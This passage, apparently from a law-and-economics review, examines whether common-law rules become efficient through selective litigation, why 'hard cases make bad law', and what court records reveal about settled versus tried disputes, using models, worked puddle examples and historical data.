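Even if bad rules attract more challenges, they may persist. Suppose a state can have either a good rule or a bad one. Someone challenges the bad rule in 30 percent of the years it is in force, and the good rule in 10 percent. Each time, the court picks one of the two rules at random, with equal odds, and that rule applies until the next challenge. In any year, the bad rule has a 15 percent chance of being replaced, and the good rule a 5 percent chance.

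If the state starts with the bad rule, its prospects improve quickly and then level off.

| Years since the start | Chance that the good rule is in force |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 74% |
| Long run | 75% |

The long-run figure is the point where gains and losses balance. If g is the share of time the good rule is in force, then 0.05g = 0.15(1 − g), which gives g = 0.75. In a country with 100 such states, about 75 would have the good rule at any time. Each year three or four of them would lose it, and about as many others would gain it.

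Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser made this objection to Rubin and Priest in 1980, using a general version of the same calculation. They accepted that selective litigation raises the share of good rules, but argued that courts choosing blindly also discard some of the good rules that litigants challenge, so the law never becomes fully efficient. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, likewise found that the law did not settle on a stable rule in 461 state appeal decisions on construction disputes.

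Judges who are not neutral can do more damage. The general formula, in a simplified form of the one that Miceli uses, is

g = bq ÷ [bq + a(1 − q)]

where b is the yearly chance of a challenge to the bad rule, a is the yearly chance of a challenge to the good one, and q is the chance that the court chooses the good rule. If judges choose the bad rule 80 percent of the time, q is 0.2 and the good rule's share falls to 43 percent. That is still better than the 20 percent it would have if people challenged both rules equally often. With these challenge rates, the good rule stays ahead until judges choose the bad one more than 75 percent of the time. If they always choose the bad one, the good rule eventually vanishes.

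The formula has no term for the strength of precedent. If judges automatically upheld the existing rule in nine challenges out of ten and decided the tenth by coin toss, the long-run share would still be 75 percent, but reaching it would take about ten times as long. A good rule would last 200 years on average instead of 20.

Miceli uses the model to explain the history of negligence, the rule that people pay for accidents only if they failed to take reasonable care. The historian Morton Horwitz had argued that American judges adopted it in the nineteenth century to help railways and other new industries. Miceli accepts that judges may have introduced it for this reason, but he doubts that they kept subsidising business. He thinks negligence has lasted because it is efficient and so people rarely challenge it. But its survival is weak evidence for this, because in the same model any rule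 that people rarely challenge will last, including one whose victims cannot afford to sue.

### Who pays for a better rule

The insurer in Rubin's story pays for a trial because it will benefit from the new rule, but other insurers will benefit without paying. An argument associated with William Landes and Richard Posner treats precedent as a public good, which people can use whether or not they helped pay for it. If a new rule is worth $1,000 to each of 100 insurers, it is worth $100,000 to them together, but none of them would pay more than $1,000 to get it. Litigants will therefore tend to pay for too little precedent.

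Hirsch (2005) argues in *Evolutionary Theories of Common Law Efficiency* that this problem gets worse because parties can spend money on evidence about the facts instead of arguments about the law. Evidence helps only the party that pays for it, and courts are usually easier to persuade about facts than about a change in the law. The insurer may therefore do better to find a witness who saw the puddle, and the court may then reach a sensible verdict without improving the rule. Hirsch adds that courts usually change the law in small steps. As a rule gets better, the gain from the next step shrinks until it no longer covers the cost of winning it.

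Underinvestment slows the improvement of the law, but one-sided investment can make the law worse. Suppose a ruling would save a supermarket chain $1,000 on each fall, and the chain expects 500 falls a year for ten years. The chain has $5 million at stake in the rule, while the shopper suing it has only her $30,000 claim. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that repeat players like the chain can settle cases that might set an unfavourable precedent and fight those that might set a favourable one. According to Zywicki's *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, Rubin later accepted the implication, writing in 1982 that litigation leads to efficient rules only if the parties represent all future interests equally. If only one side has a lasting interest, the law will come to favour that side, whether or not this is efficient.

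On Rubin's account, this condition held fairly well before industrialisation, when most disputes were between individuals or very small businesses and a plaintiff in one case could be the defendant in a later one. Large companies then acquired a lasting interest in limiting their liability. More recently, the lawyers who represent accident victims have also become repeat players, though their clients have not. Rubin and his co-author Martin Bailey argued that these lawyers, organised in a national association, gain from wider liability, more lawsuits and higher damages. They now oppose the companies, but this doesn't restore the old balance, because lawyers who earn more from each extra lawsuit have different interests from people who want to avoid being injured.

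The law can also drift towards one side when nobody is trying to influence it. *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (Hylton 2005) attributes this drift to a difference in what the parties know. A railway usually knows whether it was careless, while an injured passenger often does not. As with the supermarkets that knew their own odds, the defendants with good cases are the ones that go to trial. The courts then rule mostly on careful railways, and their opinions add to a list of practices that count as careful enough. Hylton offers this as an alternative to Horwitz's explanation of why nineteenth-century law seemed to favour railways.

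Priest argued in 1980 that new rulings would show no such drift, because the outcomes of disputes that reach judgment are about as predictable as coin tosses. Hylton's model gives the same result when neither side is better informed. When one side is better informed, the drift may be useful, because it turns what railways know about safe practice into public rules. But Hylton does not claim that the rules become steadily more efficient.

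*Litigation and the Evolution of Legal Remedies* (Fon and Parisi, 2002) models judges who differ in how willing they are to extend liability. In the model, only plaintiffs decide whether a case goes to court, and they sue when they expect to gain, which depends partly on the judge's views. Judges who like to extend liability would therefore get more opportunities to do so than other judges.

### What judges see and what they can add

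According to Hirsch's summary, Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that courts reconsider a rule only in a biased subset of the disputes to which it could apply. The rule may work well in those disputes and badly in the others, or the reverse. This objection applies even if judges are wise and want only efficient rules. Hadfield was objecting both to Posner's idea that judges aim at efficiency and to the idea that litigation improves the law without judges' help.

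A rule's faults can stay out of court when people obey it. Suppose the law requires shops to check their floors every twenty minutes. Out of 100 shops, 80 can do so cheaply. Another 15 are small shops that obey by hiring a cleaner who costs more than the falls would. The last 5 ignore the rule, and their customers fall and sue. Judges see only those 5 careless shops, so the rule looks sensible and perhaps too lenient. An efficient rule would exempt the 15 small shops, but nobody sues them because their customers don't fall, and they would have to break the rule to get their problem before a judge.

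This selection effect starts earlier than the one in Priest and Klein's model, because the rule changes how people behave and therefore which disputes arise. Publicity can also skew which cases influence policy. Schauer and Zeckhauser criticise general policies based on a few conspicuous cases in *The Trouble with Cases*.

Zywicki accepts that litigants create a demand for new rules, but argues that whether one-sided demand succeeds depends on how courts supply them. Until fairly recently, a single precedent did not firmly bind later judges, so a special interest that won a favourable ruling could not count on keeping it. English courts with overlapping powers also competed for cases, and people could avoid a court whose rules they disliked. Many rules were defaults that parties could replace by contract, and others came from custom, which is hard for any one group to manipulate. Zywicki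 thinks these protections have since weakened, making it more profitable to litigate for a favourable rule.

Zywicki's view of precedent conflicts with the two-rule model, in which the strength of precedent affects only how fast the law changes. The model takes the rate of challenges as given, whereas Zywicki expects a special interest to spend more on a precedent that will last longer, so strong precedent would also change who goes to court. His view seems more realistic for companies that plan years ahead. His historical account is less secure, since he assumes for the sake of argument that the common law used to be efficient and has become less so. Competition between courts may also have done harm, because plaintiffs usually choose where to sue and a court that wants their business has a reason to favour them.

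*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) gives judges a more active part. They have their own biases, and they change the law by distinguishing precedents, which means accepting a precedent but holding that some further fact makes the present case different. In the paper's example, a dog bites someone while off its leash. The two facts that matter are how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. All combinations are equally common, and the owner should pay if the two numbers add up to at least 1.

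In the first dispute, only the dog's aggressiveness comes up. The best an even-handed judge can do is make owners pay if the dog scores above 0.5. This rule is wrong in 25 percent of possible cases. In half of those, owners of gentle dogs in crowded places are wrongly excused, and in the other half, owners of fierce dogs in empty places wrongly pay. Later, a gentle dog bites someone in a playground, and a second even-handed judge takes the crowd into account. From then on, the owner of a gentle dog pays if the place scores above 0.75 for crowding, and the owner of a fierce dog pays if it scores above 0.25. Errors fall to 12.5 percent.

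If the second judge is extremely biased towards owners, that judge will excuse every owner of a gentle dog, and every owner of a fierce dog in a place that scores below 0.5. The error rate stays at 25 percent, but every error favours the owner. Some changes are therefore harmful, but Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that distinguishing improves the law on average if judges find it easy enough, because opposite biases tend to cancel out while the added fact remains. They call this the Cardozo Theorem, after the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that the eccentricities of judges balance one another. Moderate disagreement can help, because it gives judges a reason to revisit a crude rule.

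The theorem assumes that judges dislike mistakes, even those that favour the side they prefer. A judge who cared only about helping owners could excuse every owner. A fully efficient rule requires much stricter conditions: all judges must be unbiased, the two kinds of error must be equally harmful, and changing the law must take little effort. The model also assumes that a case about crowding eventually reaches an appeal court. If owners settled every playground case, the first rule would remain, with its 25 percent error rate, however willing judges were to improve it.

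### Courts that learn from the cases they choose

The judges in these models know which verdicts they want, but in *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010), all judges want efficient verdicts and do not know where the decision standard should be. When a case arrives, the court can either investigate it fully, which costs C and reveals the right verdict, or rely on the nearest precedents, which costs nothing but may lead to an error that costs society L.

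Their numerical example concerns children hurt in a sand pit, but it also works for puddles between 0 and 50 minutes old. Suppose the court has learned that a shop should not pay for a 10-minute-old puddle but should pay for a 40-minute-old one. It follows the first ruling for puddles up to 20 minutes old and the second for those over 30 minutes old, and investigates only the cases in between. When a case involves a 29-minute-old puddle, the court investigates and finds that the shop should not pay. It now knows that the standard is between 29 and 40 minutes, and decides to investigate only puddles between 32 and 37 minutes old.

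A shopper who slipped on a puddle that had been there for 31 minutes would have won before this ruling and will lose after it. Baker and Mezzetti show that a court that learns will sometimes break the principle that like cases should be treated alike. If it stuck to its earlier reading of the precedents, it would knowingly make more mistakes.

It never makes sense for the court to investigate every uncertain case. A puddle of 10 minutes and a few seconds is so close to a known case that an error is very unlikely. In the middle of the uncertain range, however, relying on precedent is no better than guessing, and costs L/2 on average. If C is no more than L/2, the court keeps investigating and eventually learns the standard exactly. If C is higher, it stops once the uncertain range has shrunk to

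Δ = 4(1 − δ)(2C − L) ÷ δL

where Δ is a share of the whole scale and δ is the weight that the court gives to the next period compared with the present one. If an error costs $20,000, an investigation costs $15,000 and δ is 0.9, then Δ is about 0.22, or 11 minutes on the 50-minute scale. The court then puts the standard in the middle of the remaining range and leaves it there, although it will almost certainly be a little wrong. It would be wasteful to correct it.

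In Baker and Mezzetti's model, cases reach the court at random, and the court chooses which ones to study. Baker and Mezzetti note that the results would be the same if the parties settled every case whose verdict was already certain. This selection does no harm because the cases lie on a line in a known order. If a shop does not have to pay when a puddle has been on its floor for 29 minutes, it does not have to pay when the puddle has been there for 28, so no court needs to hear the second case.

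In many areas of law, similar facts can lead to surprisingly different answers. *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark 2017) models this, using police searches as its example. Judges can roughly order searches by their facts, but they cannot tell exactly how intrusive a search is until they study it. The model represents intrusiveness along that ordering as Brownian motion, a random path that has a general direction but rises and falls unpredictably. A supervising court can study one case at a time and announce exactly how intrusive the search is. Lower courts decide the remaining cases by analogy, which in this model means estimating intrusiveness from a straight line between the nearest precedents on either side.

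Suppose there are precedents at points 0 and 10 on the line of facts. The search at 0 scored +1, which is acceptable, and the search at 10 scored −3, which is not. A straight line between them crosses zero at 2.5, so the case there is the closest call, with a 50 percent chance that a lower court will get it wrong. The most novel case is at 5, as far as possible from both precedents. If p is a case's position, the variance of its score is

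p(10 − p)σ² ÷ 10

where σ² measures how unpredictable this area of law is. The variance is about 1.9σ² at the closest call and 2.5σ² at the most novel case.

Callander and Clark prove that the best case for a supervising court to take is almost always somewhere between the closest call and the most novel case, though many lawyers would expect it to take one of those two. Lower courts are likely to make errors on the closest call, but these tend to be less serious because the true score is probably near zero. Errors are less likely on the most novel case but can be worse. The supervising court must also consider neighbouring cases, since lower courts will draw their lines through whatever score it announces. In this example, the best case has an expected score below zero. Lower courts would probably have decided it correctly anyway, but the supervising court takes it to find out how far below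 zero the score is.

If Priest and Klein are right about which disputes go to trial, litigants will bring a court many close cases and fewer of the cases it would learn most from. A court that chooses its own cases can only partly correct this. Miceli notes that even the US Supreme Court does not control the population of cases from which it picks.

A new search looks like an easy case when the searches on both sides of it were acceptable. It is probably acceptable too, and then a ruling on it changes nothing. But the random path may have dipped below zero in between, and only a ruling would reveal this exception. Callander and Clark find that such a discovery is always less likely than not but has a large effect when it happens, because it adds two new dividing lines to the law. (In their model the law can become more complicated but never simpler.) However, parties who expect the same verdict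 usually settle, so selection for close cases can leave exceptions hidden in areas that everyone thinks are clear.

These results hold for a court that shares the lower courts' goals and thinks only about the current period. A court that planned further ahead might choose different cases, though Callander and Clark believe this would strengthen their conclusions.

### When rulings change the next cases

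Baker and Mezzetti deliberately leave out the effect of rulings on people's behaviour. In their model, the same range of cases keeps arising whatever the court has ruled. Parameswaran (2018), in *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law*, lets past decisions change which cases arise. His court also has to learn the ideal rule, but as the law develops, people have less reason to do anything legally controversial. Cases the court could learn from stop arising, and the law settles while some of it is still uncertain.

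The supermarket example shows how this might happen. Suppose the court has ruled that shops need not pay for 15-minute puddles but must pay for 25-minute ones. If frequent mopping is cheap, every shop will mop at least every 15 minutes. No shopper will then slip on a 20-minute puddle, so the court will never find out whether shops should pay for one, and shops may go on mopping more often than an efficient rule would require. Baker and Mezzetti's court stops learning because investigating takes too many resources, whereas this court stops because it has no such cases to investigate, even if it is willing. The scope of the court's opinions can influence what happens next, and Parameswaran uses this feedback between rulings and cases to explain when a court will write broadly or narrowly.

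Parties may also keep informative cases away from a court on purpose. *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (Parameswaran and Samuel, 2025) models parties who consider the effect on the law when they choose which disputes to litigate. Clearer law typically benefits defendants in this model. One plausible reason is that uncertainty makes people overcautious. Baker and Mezzetti cite earlier work by John Calfee and Richard Craswell showing that a vague negligence standard can lead people to take too much care.

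Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to settle or drop a case even if going to court would cost them nothing. For example, suppose a safety inspector can sue supermarkets over wet floors. While the legal standard is unclear, most supermarkets mop more than they need to. If the inspector sues over a puddle left for 20 minutes and loses, they will all take less care. An inspector who thinks about the long run may prefer not to sue that supermarket. Parameswaran and Samuel link this behaviour to regulatory capture, the tendency of some regulators to serve the industry they are supposed to control.

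Defendants who think about the long run have the opposite incentive. They may create a test case by forcing the plaintiff to bring a suit it would otherwise have avoided. A supermarket chain could announce that it will mop every 20 minutes and dare the inspector to object. The 15 small shops in the earlier example could bring their problem before a judge the same way, if one of them were willing to risk losing.

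## Whether rules made from unusual cases are worse rules

If one of the 15 small shops did get its problem before an appeal court, the judges would have to decide whether that shop must pay and give a reason that later courts would apply to other shops. Lawyers have long suspected that the first task interferes with the second, hence the saying that hard cases make bad law. Priest and Klein's model and its rivals concern which disputes reach a judge, but the saying is about what the judge then does with them, so it could be true even if disputes reached court at random.

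### What makes a case hard

Shahshahani (2021), in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, separates three meanings of "hard". A case may involve special hardship, because the ordinary rule would hurt someone badly for a reason the rule ignores. It may be important, meaning that many people care who wins. Or it may be difficult, because existing law does not settle it. Shahshahani measures difficulty by how close the facts are to the decision standard, so a difficult case is a boundary case. A shopper who slips on a 19-minute-old puddle has a difficult case even if she is barely bruised.

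The saying that hard cases make bad law began with cases of hardship. In *Hodgens v. Hodgens* (1837), a husband whose wealthy wife had left him asked for money from her property to support their children. The law put no such duty on a mother while the father was alive, but a court in Dublin granted him the money so that the children would not be destitute. The House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Wynford remarked that he had heard the saying, so it was probably already in use. Five years later, in *Winterbottom v. Wright*, a coach driver hurt in an accident sued the man who had supplied the coach, blaming hidden defects. The court dismissed his claim because the supplier owed a duty only to the party that had contracted for the coach. Baron Rolfe admitted that this was a hardship for the driver but thought it should not influence the court.

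In both cases the judges cited the saying as a reason to leave the rule alone, so neither is an example of a hard case making bad law. *Winterbottom* may even count against the saying. In 1916 New York's highest court let a consumer sue a careless manufacturer he had no contract with, and the House of Lords did much the same in 1932. If those courts were right, the driver's hardship was a sign that the old rule was bad.

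A more recent court did give in. Cindy Lee Garcia had a small part in what she took to be an action film. The finished film was an attack on the prophet Muhammad, with her lines dubbed over, and she received death threats. A minor performer normally has no copyright in a film, but in 2014 a panel of a federal appeals court stretched copyright law so that she could get the trailer taken off YouTube. A larger group of the same court's judges reversed the ruling a year later.

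In 1904, Oliver Wendell Holmes extended the saying, writing that "great cases, like hard cases, make bad law". He was dissenting in *Northern Securities Co. v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court sided with Theodore Roosevelt's government and struck down a merger of competing railways that had created the world's largest company. By a great case he meant one that stirs strong feelings at the time, whether or not it matters much for later law. He thought such feelings exert "a kind of hydraulic pressure" that bends even settled principles. Shahshahani suggests that judges could resist the pressure in Garcia's case because the hardship fell on only one person.

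As far as Shahshahani knows, nobody has used the saying "hard cases make bad law" to mean that cases that are difficult to decide make bad law, so the saying's long history is not evidence that they do. These difficult cases are the ones Priest and Klein expect at trial, and the ones a developer gets by asking a language model for close calls.

### How one case comes to represent a class

Holmes thought that great cases distort the law but ordinary ones do not. In 1870 he had praised the common law for deciding the case first and finding the principle afterwards. Schauer's 2006 paper *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* argued that ordinary cases can distort the law in the same way as great ones, and that judges might make better rules with no dispute in front of them.

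He starts from the fact that a ruling affects more than its own case. Even a court that announces no rule gives a reason, and a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. Lawyers treat these reasons as law. All 222 briefs they filed in the US Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004 quoted one of the court's earlier decisions.

To choose a good rule, judges need some idea of all the cases it will cover. Schauer argues that they tend to form this idea from the case they are deciding, because it is vivid and recent while the others are only imagined. They also feel bound to treat the people in front of them fairly, so they tend to choose whichever rule gives the right result in that case. This does no harm if the case is typical, but a rule chosen to suit an unusual case will fit many of the others badly.

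Suppose a shop ought to pay when someone slips on a puddle that has been on its floor for more than twenty minutes, or one that an employee saw and left there. The existing rule covers only the first case. A shopper then slips on a five-minute-old puddle that the manager had just stepped over, and she deserves to win. With this manager in mind, the judges wrongly assume that staff usually know about puddles, and they rule that shops must pay for any puddle at least five minutes old. But of the 400 people a year who slip on puddles between five and twenty minutes old, only 20 slip on one that an employee had seen. The new rule corrects the verdicts in those 20 cases but makes the other 380 wrong. An exception only for puddles that staff had seen would have given the right verdict in all 400.

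Schauer thinks something similar happened in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), in which the Supreme Court said how judges should screen expert witnesses. The expert blamed a defect for the failure of a tyre that its owner had driven bald and repaired badly several times. The Court wrote a rule suited to bogus experts without serious data on how many experts are bogus.

His best-known example is *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), in which a powerful official had won a libel verdict that threatened the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for officials to win such suits. No other country adopted the rule in the following forty years, and Schauer doubts that the same judges would have chosen it without those facts. But American law generally protects speech more strongly than other countries' laws do, so the facts of one lawsuit may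 not be the main reason for the difference. Schauer doesn't claim that the rule is wrong, and he admits that his examples may be unrepresentative. They make it plausible that unusual cases distort rules, but they don't show how often this happens.

### What the experiments measured

Schauer relies on three findings from psychology. Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so people expect more hurricanes if there was one last week. Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust it too little. Issue framing is the tendency to concentrate on whatever considerations a speaker emphasises.

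Support for these findings was uneven when Schauer wrote. Psychologists disagreed about whether easily remembered examples are usually a good guide. Anchoring had firmer support, since experimenters had found it in judges, and it often persisted after they warned people about it. However, Sherwin notes in *Judges as Rulemakers* that anchoring mainly affects numerical estimates. It is better evidence that a case could shift the twenty-minute figure than that it could shape the wording of a rule. Schauer takes his definition of issue framing from an article by the political scientist James Druckman about how competition and deliberation can make framing effects irrelevant. Courts have plenty of both, as each side's lawyer urges the judge to see the case differently.

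A real case also gives judges information that a person drafting a rule in the abstract would not have. Schauer replies that the experiments already allow for this, since people also learn something from last week's hurricane and still overreact to it. The comparison seems hasty, because one more hurricane adds little to decades of weather records, whereas the first lawsuit over a new kind of accident may give a court most of what it knows about the subject.

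Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, describes experiments closer to a court's work. In one, Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland had people read about a man who survived a plane crash and then died trying to walk to safety. People wanted to award more compensation if he had almost reached safety, although his life was worth the same and the airline was no more to blame. Rachlinski doubts that any legislature would write such a distinction into law, but it can easily influence someone who sees only one case.

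In another experiment, Cass Sunstein and colleagues asked people to set punitive damages for a shocking fraud and for a serious injury caused by a reckless manufacturer. The fraud drew higher awards when each person saw only one case, but people who saw both awarded more for the injury. They explain that the fraud was outrageous compared with most frauds, while the injury looked fairly ordinary for an injury. Only people who saw both cases compared fraud with physical harm.

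In the experiment nearest to Schauer's claim, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people whether a man was liable for posting allegedly defamatory messages on an internet bulletin board. The answer depended partly on whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper, which has more protection from libel suits. Some participants read good things about the man's character and others read bad things. Those who read good things tended to decide in his favour and changed their view of the analogy to match, so one man's character affected their answer to a question about every bulletin board. But the participants did not write a rule for other people to follow, and Rachlinski claims only that sympathy could affect legal rules if judges strive for the same consistency. To test Schauer's claim directly, researchers would ask some people to write a rule after deciding a case and others to write one without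 a case, then apply both groups' rules to the same range of disputes.

Schauer also suspects that real cases distort judgment more than imagined ones, but he offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. If he is right, generated cases may mislead the people who rule on them less than lawsuits mislead judges, although those people still have to reach a verdict.

### When the court knows its case is unusual

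Schauer's judges mistake an odd case for a typical one. The court in Shahshahani's formal model makes no such mistake. It knows which general rule is best, and it sometimes chooses a worse one because it also cares about the people before it. Its payoff is

U = −|r − H| + eR

where r is the rule it announces and H is the best rule, both marked as points on a scale. R is 1 if the present case gets the right verdict and 0 if it does not, and e is how much the court cares about that verdict, which is the model's measure of importance.

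When the law can take account of every relevant fact, the best rule also gives the right verdict, and the court adopts it. The best rule and the right verdict can conflict when the rule cannot take account of some relevant facts, perhaps because they are too hard to prove or because the legislature has excluded them.

The supermarket case can follow Gennaioli and Shleifer's dog-bite example, with the puddle's age (where 1 is forty minutes) and the shopper's hardship as the two scores. Unlike in that example, the court can never add hardship to its rule. The best rule about age alone again sets the standard at 0.5, or twenty minutes, and gives the wrong verdict in 25 percent of cases.

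Suppose a shopper with a hardship score of 0.95 sues over a 14-minute-old puddle, which scores 0.35. She ought to win but would lose under the twenty-minute rule. The court can help her only by lowering the standard to 14 minutes, a shift of 0.15, and it will do so if e is greater than 0.15. About 27 percent of later verdicts will then be wrong. If her puddle had been only four minutes old, the court would have had to shift the standard by 0.4. It would do so only if it cared much more about the case, and 41 percent of later verdicts would then be wrong.

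These figures illustrate Shahshahani's main results for a single court. A case with no special hardship never makes bad law, however important or difficult it is. Among cases with a special hardship, important ones and difficult ones are more likely to make bad law. But when a difficult case makes bad law, it does less damage, because a small shift is enough to change the verdict. If cases arrive at random and e is evenly spread between 0 and 0.5, the average shift is only 1/48 of the scale, or 50 seconds for the puddles. Boundary cases are therefore harmless in this model unless something else about them pulls the court away from the best rule. This is reassuring only if the court already knows the best rule, and Schauer doubts that it does.

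A lawyer who picks cases in order to change the law can reduce the distortion, even if the rule she wants is very different from the best one. In the model, she can turn down a case, and the court then hears a random one instead. She turns down cases that would move the law far from the rule she wants, and many of these would also have moved it far from the best rule. This helps only if her influence is modest. If a lawyer with extreme aims can keep waiting for the perfect case, the law ends up worse than it would with randomly chosen cases.

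Shahshahani sees equity, the power of courts to excuse a person from the strict application of a rule, as a way to protect the rule. A court that can excuse one person does not need to change the law for everyone. This would help only when judges recognize that a case is exceptional, since judges who mistake it for a typical case would see no reason to use the power.

### Whether other cases repair the rule

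A bad rule may not last, because later courts can sometimes limit it. According to Tyler's *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2020), most courts treat a statement in an opinion as a holding, the part that binds later courts, only if the outcome depended on it. The shopper in the careless manager's store could have won under a rule about puddles that staff had seen, so a later court could say that the five-minute rule was broader than the case required and limit it. Several state courts and one federal appeals court have less room to limit rules this way, because they count any express ruling on an issue in the case as a holding.

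Schauer answers that a court needs a new case before it can narrow an old ruling. Once shops must pay for five-minute puddles, a shopper who slips on a ten-minute puddle that nobody had noticed has a clear claim, and parties usually settle clear claims. Most of the 380 mistakes would then occur in settlements that no judge sees. A supermarket chain that expects many such claims may pay to fight one, so the rule could still change, though perhaps not for a long time. The biased sample that Hadfield described can also harm good rules. If a rule works 99 percent of the time and people litigate mainly the other 1 percent, judges may think it needs fixing.

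Sherwin agrees that a single case can mislead judges, but she thinks their working habits partly protect them. A judge who wants to change a rule must first read the earlier decisions, and will normally find at least one in which the rule worked well. One or two such examples may weaken the present case's influence. If no rule applies, the judge looks for analogies. In a dispute over who owns a cave, the judge might turn to decisions about who owns the minerals under a piece of land. Sherwin thinks analogies have little logical force, but looking for them makes a judge consider more situations and tends to keep rulings narrow.

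She acknowledges that she has no data. Her remedy also helps least when a court faces a new question, as the Supreme Court largely did with libel in *Sullivan*. The earlier decisions a judge reads come from litigated disputes too, so they are subject to the same selection effect.

Lawyers who defend the common law also say that concrete facts reveal problems that drafters miss when they write rules in the abstract. Drafters do miss a lot. Rachlinski mentions a racketeering law that Congress aimed at the mafia but litigants later used against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Similarly, Congress meant the alternative minimum tax for a few wealthy people who paid no income tax, but by 2000 government auditors expected it to reach as many as 17 million taxpayers within ten years.

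People can also reason better about concrete situations. In a well-known puzzle, people see four cards marked E, F, 3 and 8 and must choose which two to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an odd number on the back. Fewer than a quarter choose correctly (E and 8). About three-quarters succeed when the same puzzle is about which customers in a bar to check for under-age drinking. However, the bar version helps because it is familiar. An unusual lawsuit is just as concrete, but it may bring the wrong comparison to mind.

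Legislators react to striking events too. Schauer concedes that Megan's Law, which requires officials to tell communities about sex offenders, was largely a response to the murder of one child. He argues that such distortion is common in legislatures but almost built into courts, because judges always have a case before them. Rachlinski adds that legislators can decline to hear emotional testimony and are used to trade-offs from drawing up budgets. But they have to satisfy competing interests, and they often pass laws without knowing what they will cost. Rachlinski concludes that neither legislation nor case-by-case decision is better in general, and that deciding case by case is more likely to produce simple rules.

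Schauer advises courts to decide early cases narrowly, or without giving reasons, and to announce a general rule only after seeing a range of examples. The experiment on fraud and injury supports this, since people who saw two cases side by side judged them differently from people who saw only one. The US Supreme Court can follow the advice more easily than most courts because it chooses its cases. In the term that began in October 2003, it gave full opinions in 83 of 7,781 cases. Even there, a first case may affect how judges see later ones.

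## What court records and bargaining experiments show

If the shopper settles her broken-wrist claim for $8,000, nobody finds out whether she would have won at trial, and the sum will probably stay secret. Researchers can count how many trials plaintiffs win, but in the models with private information, that figure is compatible with almost any win rate the settled claims would have had at trial. To learn how tried disputes differ from settled ones, researchers have to judge both by the same measure. A few studies have done this, relying on medical reviewers, medieval jurors and confidential payment records. Most others have data only on trials and must make assumptions about settled disputes.

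### Judging settled and tried disputes alike

In *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, Studdert and Mello (2007) studied 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five insurers. Physicians read the files and judged whether a medical error had harmed the patient, regardless of how the claim had ended. Klerman and Lee call this perhaps the best test of the trial selection hypothesis. They report that 10 percent of the claims with an error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those without one. If claims with and without an error were equally common, those without one would make up about 70 percent of trials. Someone who saw only the trials would greatly overestimate how often patients sue without good reason.

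These figures show that malpractice trials lean towards weak claims. They don't show whether the tried claims were close, because a claim without an error may be hopeless or may only just fall short. They also don't show whether private information or unequal stakes is the cause. The reviewers' opinion is not a court's verdict, either. Studdert and Mello found that payment decisions were more likely to differ from the reviewers' opinion, in either direction, when the reviewers thought it was a close call whether there had been an error. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable.

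A much older set of records contains actual verdicts on settled disputes. In thirteenth-century England, victims of crime or their relatives brought many prosecutions themselves and often dropped them in return for payment. One victim, John son of Benedict, had caught Ivo Quarel and others fishing without permission. Ivo hit him on the head with a hatchet, took him by boat to another county and planted a blanket and some linen on him to make him look like a thief. John prosecuted Ivo and the others but later settled, and he told the royal judges that he did not want to continue. The judges took a verdict from the jury anyway, and Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

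From 1239, judges usually sent settled cases to a jury. They could do this without the prosecutor's evidence because jurors were local men who were supposed to know the facts before the trial. Because judges visited each county only every few years, many defendants who settled probably had not heard of the new policy. Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* compared the verdicts in 240 prosecutions from 1239 to 1263. Some defendants were guilty of only part of the charge, or of a lesser offence, such as simple battery instead of maiming.

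| How the prosecution ended | Cases | Innocent | Partly guilty | Guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor dropped it | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| Parties settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Parties went to trial | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |

(Klerman and Lee's review gives the 82 and 37 percent the wrong way round. The tables in Klerman's own article leave no doubt about which is which.)

This study comes closest to the pattern in the wet-floor example. Prosecutors mostly dropped cases against innocent defendants, guilty defendants mostly paid to settle, and the contested cases were a mixture. Partial verdicts were nearly four times as common in contested cases as in settled ones, which suggests the parties fought over cases near the border between two verdicts. The contested cases still favoured defendants. Klerman thinks this is because defendants had more at stake, since a guilty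 defendant usually paid a large fine to the king while a successful prosecutor received no money. But defendants probably also knew better than anyone whether they were guilty, so the medieval evidence can't separate the effect of unequal stakes from that of private information any better than the malpractice files can.

The records also lack verdicts for 68 of the 128 cases that certainly settled. If none of those defendants had been guilty as charged, the share of guilty defendants in settled cases would fall from 82 to 38 percent, almost the same as in contested ones. Klerman considers it implausible that the missing verdicts would differ so sharply from the recorded ones. But in another 100 cases the jury did not report whether the parties had settled or the prosecutor had given up. Jurors may also sometimes have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt.

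The new policy changed which disputes reached the judges. Defendants became reluctant to pay for a settlement that might not protect them, and victims brought only about a third as many prosecutions as when judges respected settlements. The judges had removed the selection caused by settlements, but they strengthened the selection that occurred earlier, when victims decided whether to prosecute.

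### Similar payments in New York

The main evidence against strong selection comes from New York City. Since 1957, courts there have required most lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to report how each case ended and how much was paid, even if the client settled without suing. In *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) studied the nearly 293,000 confidential reports that lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx filed from 2004 to 2013. The average settlement was $89,168, close to the average judgment of $92,534, which counts the 71 percent of judgments in which the plaintiff received nothing.

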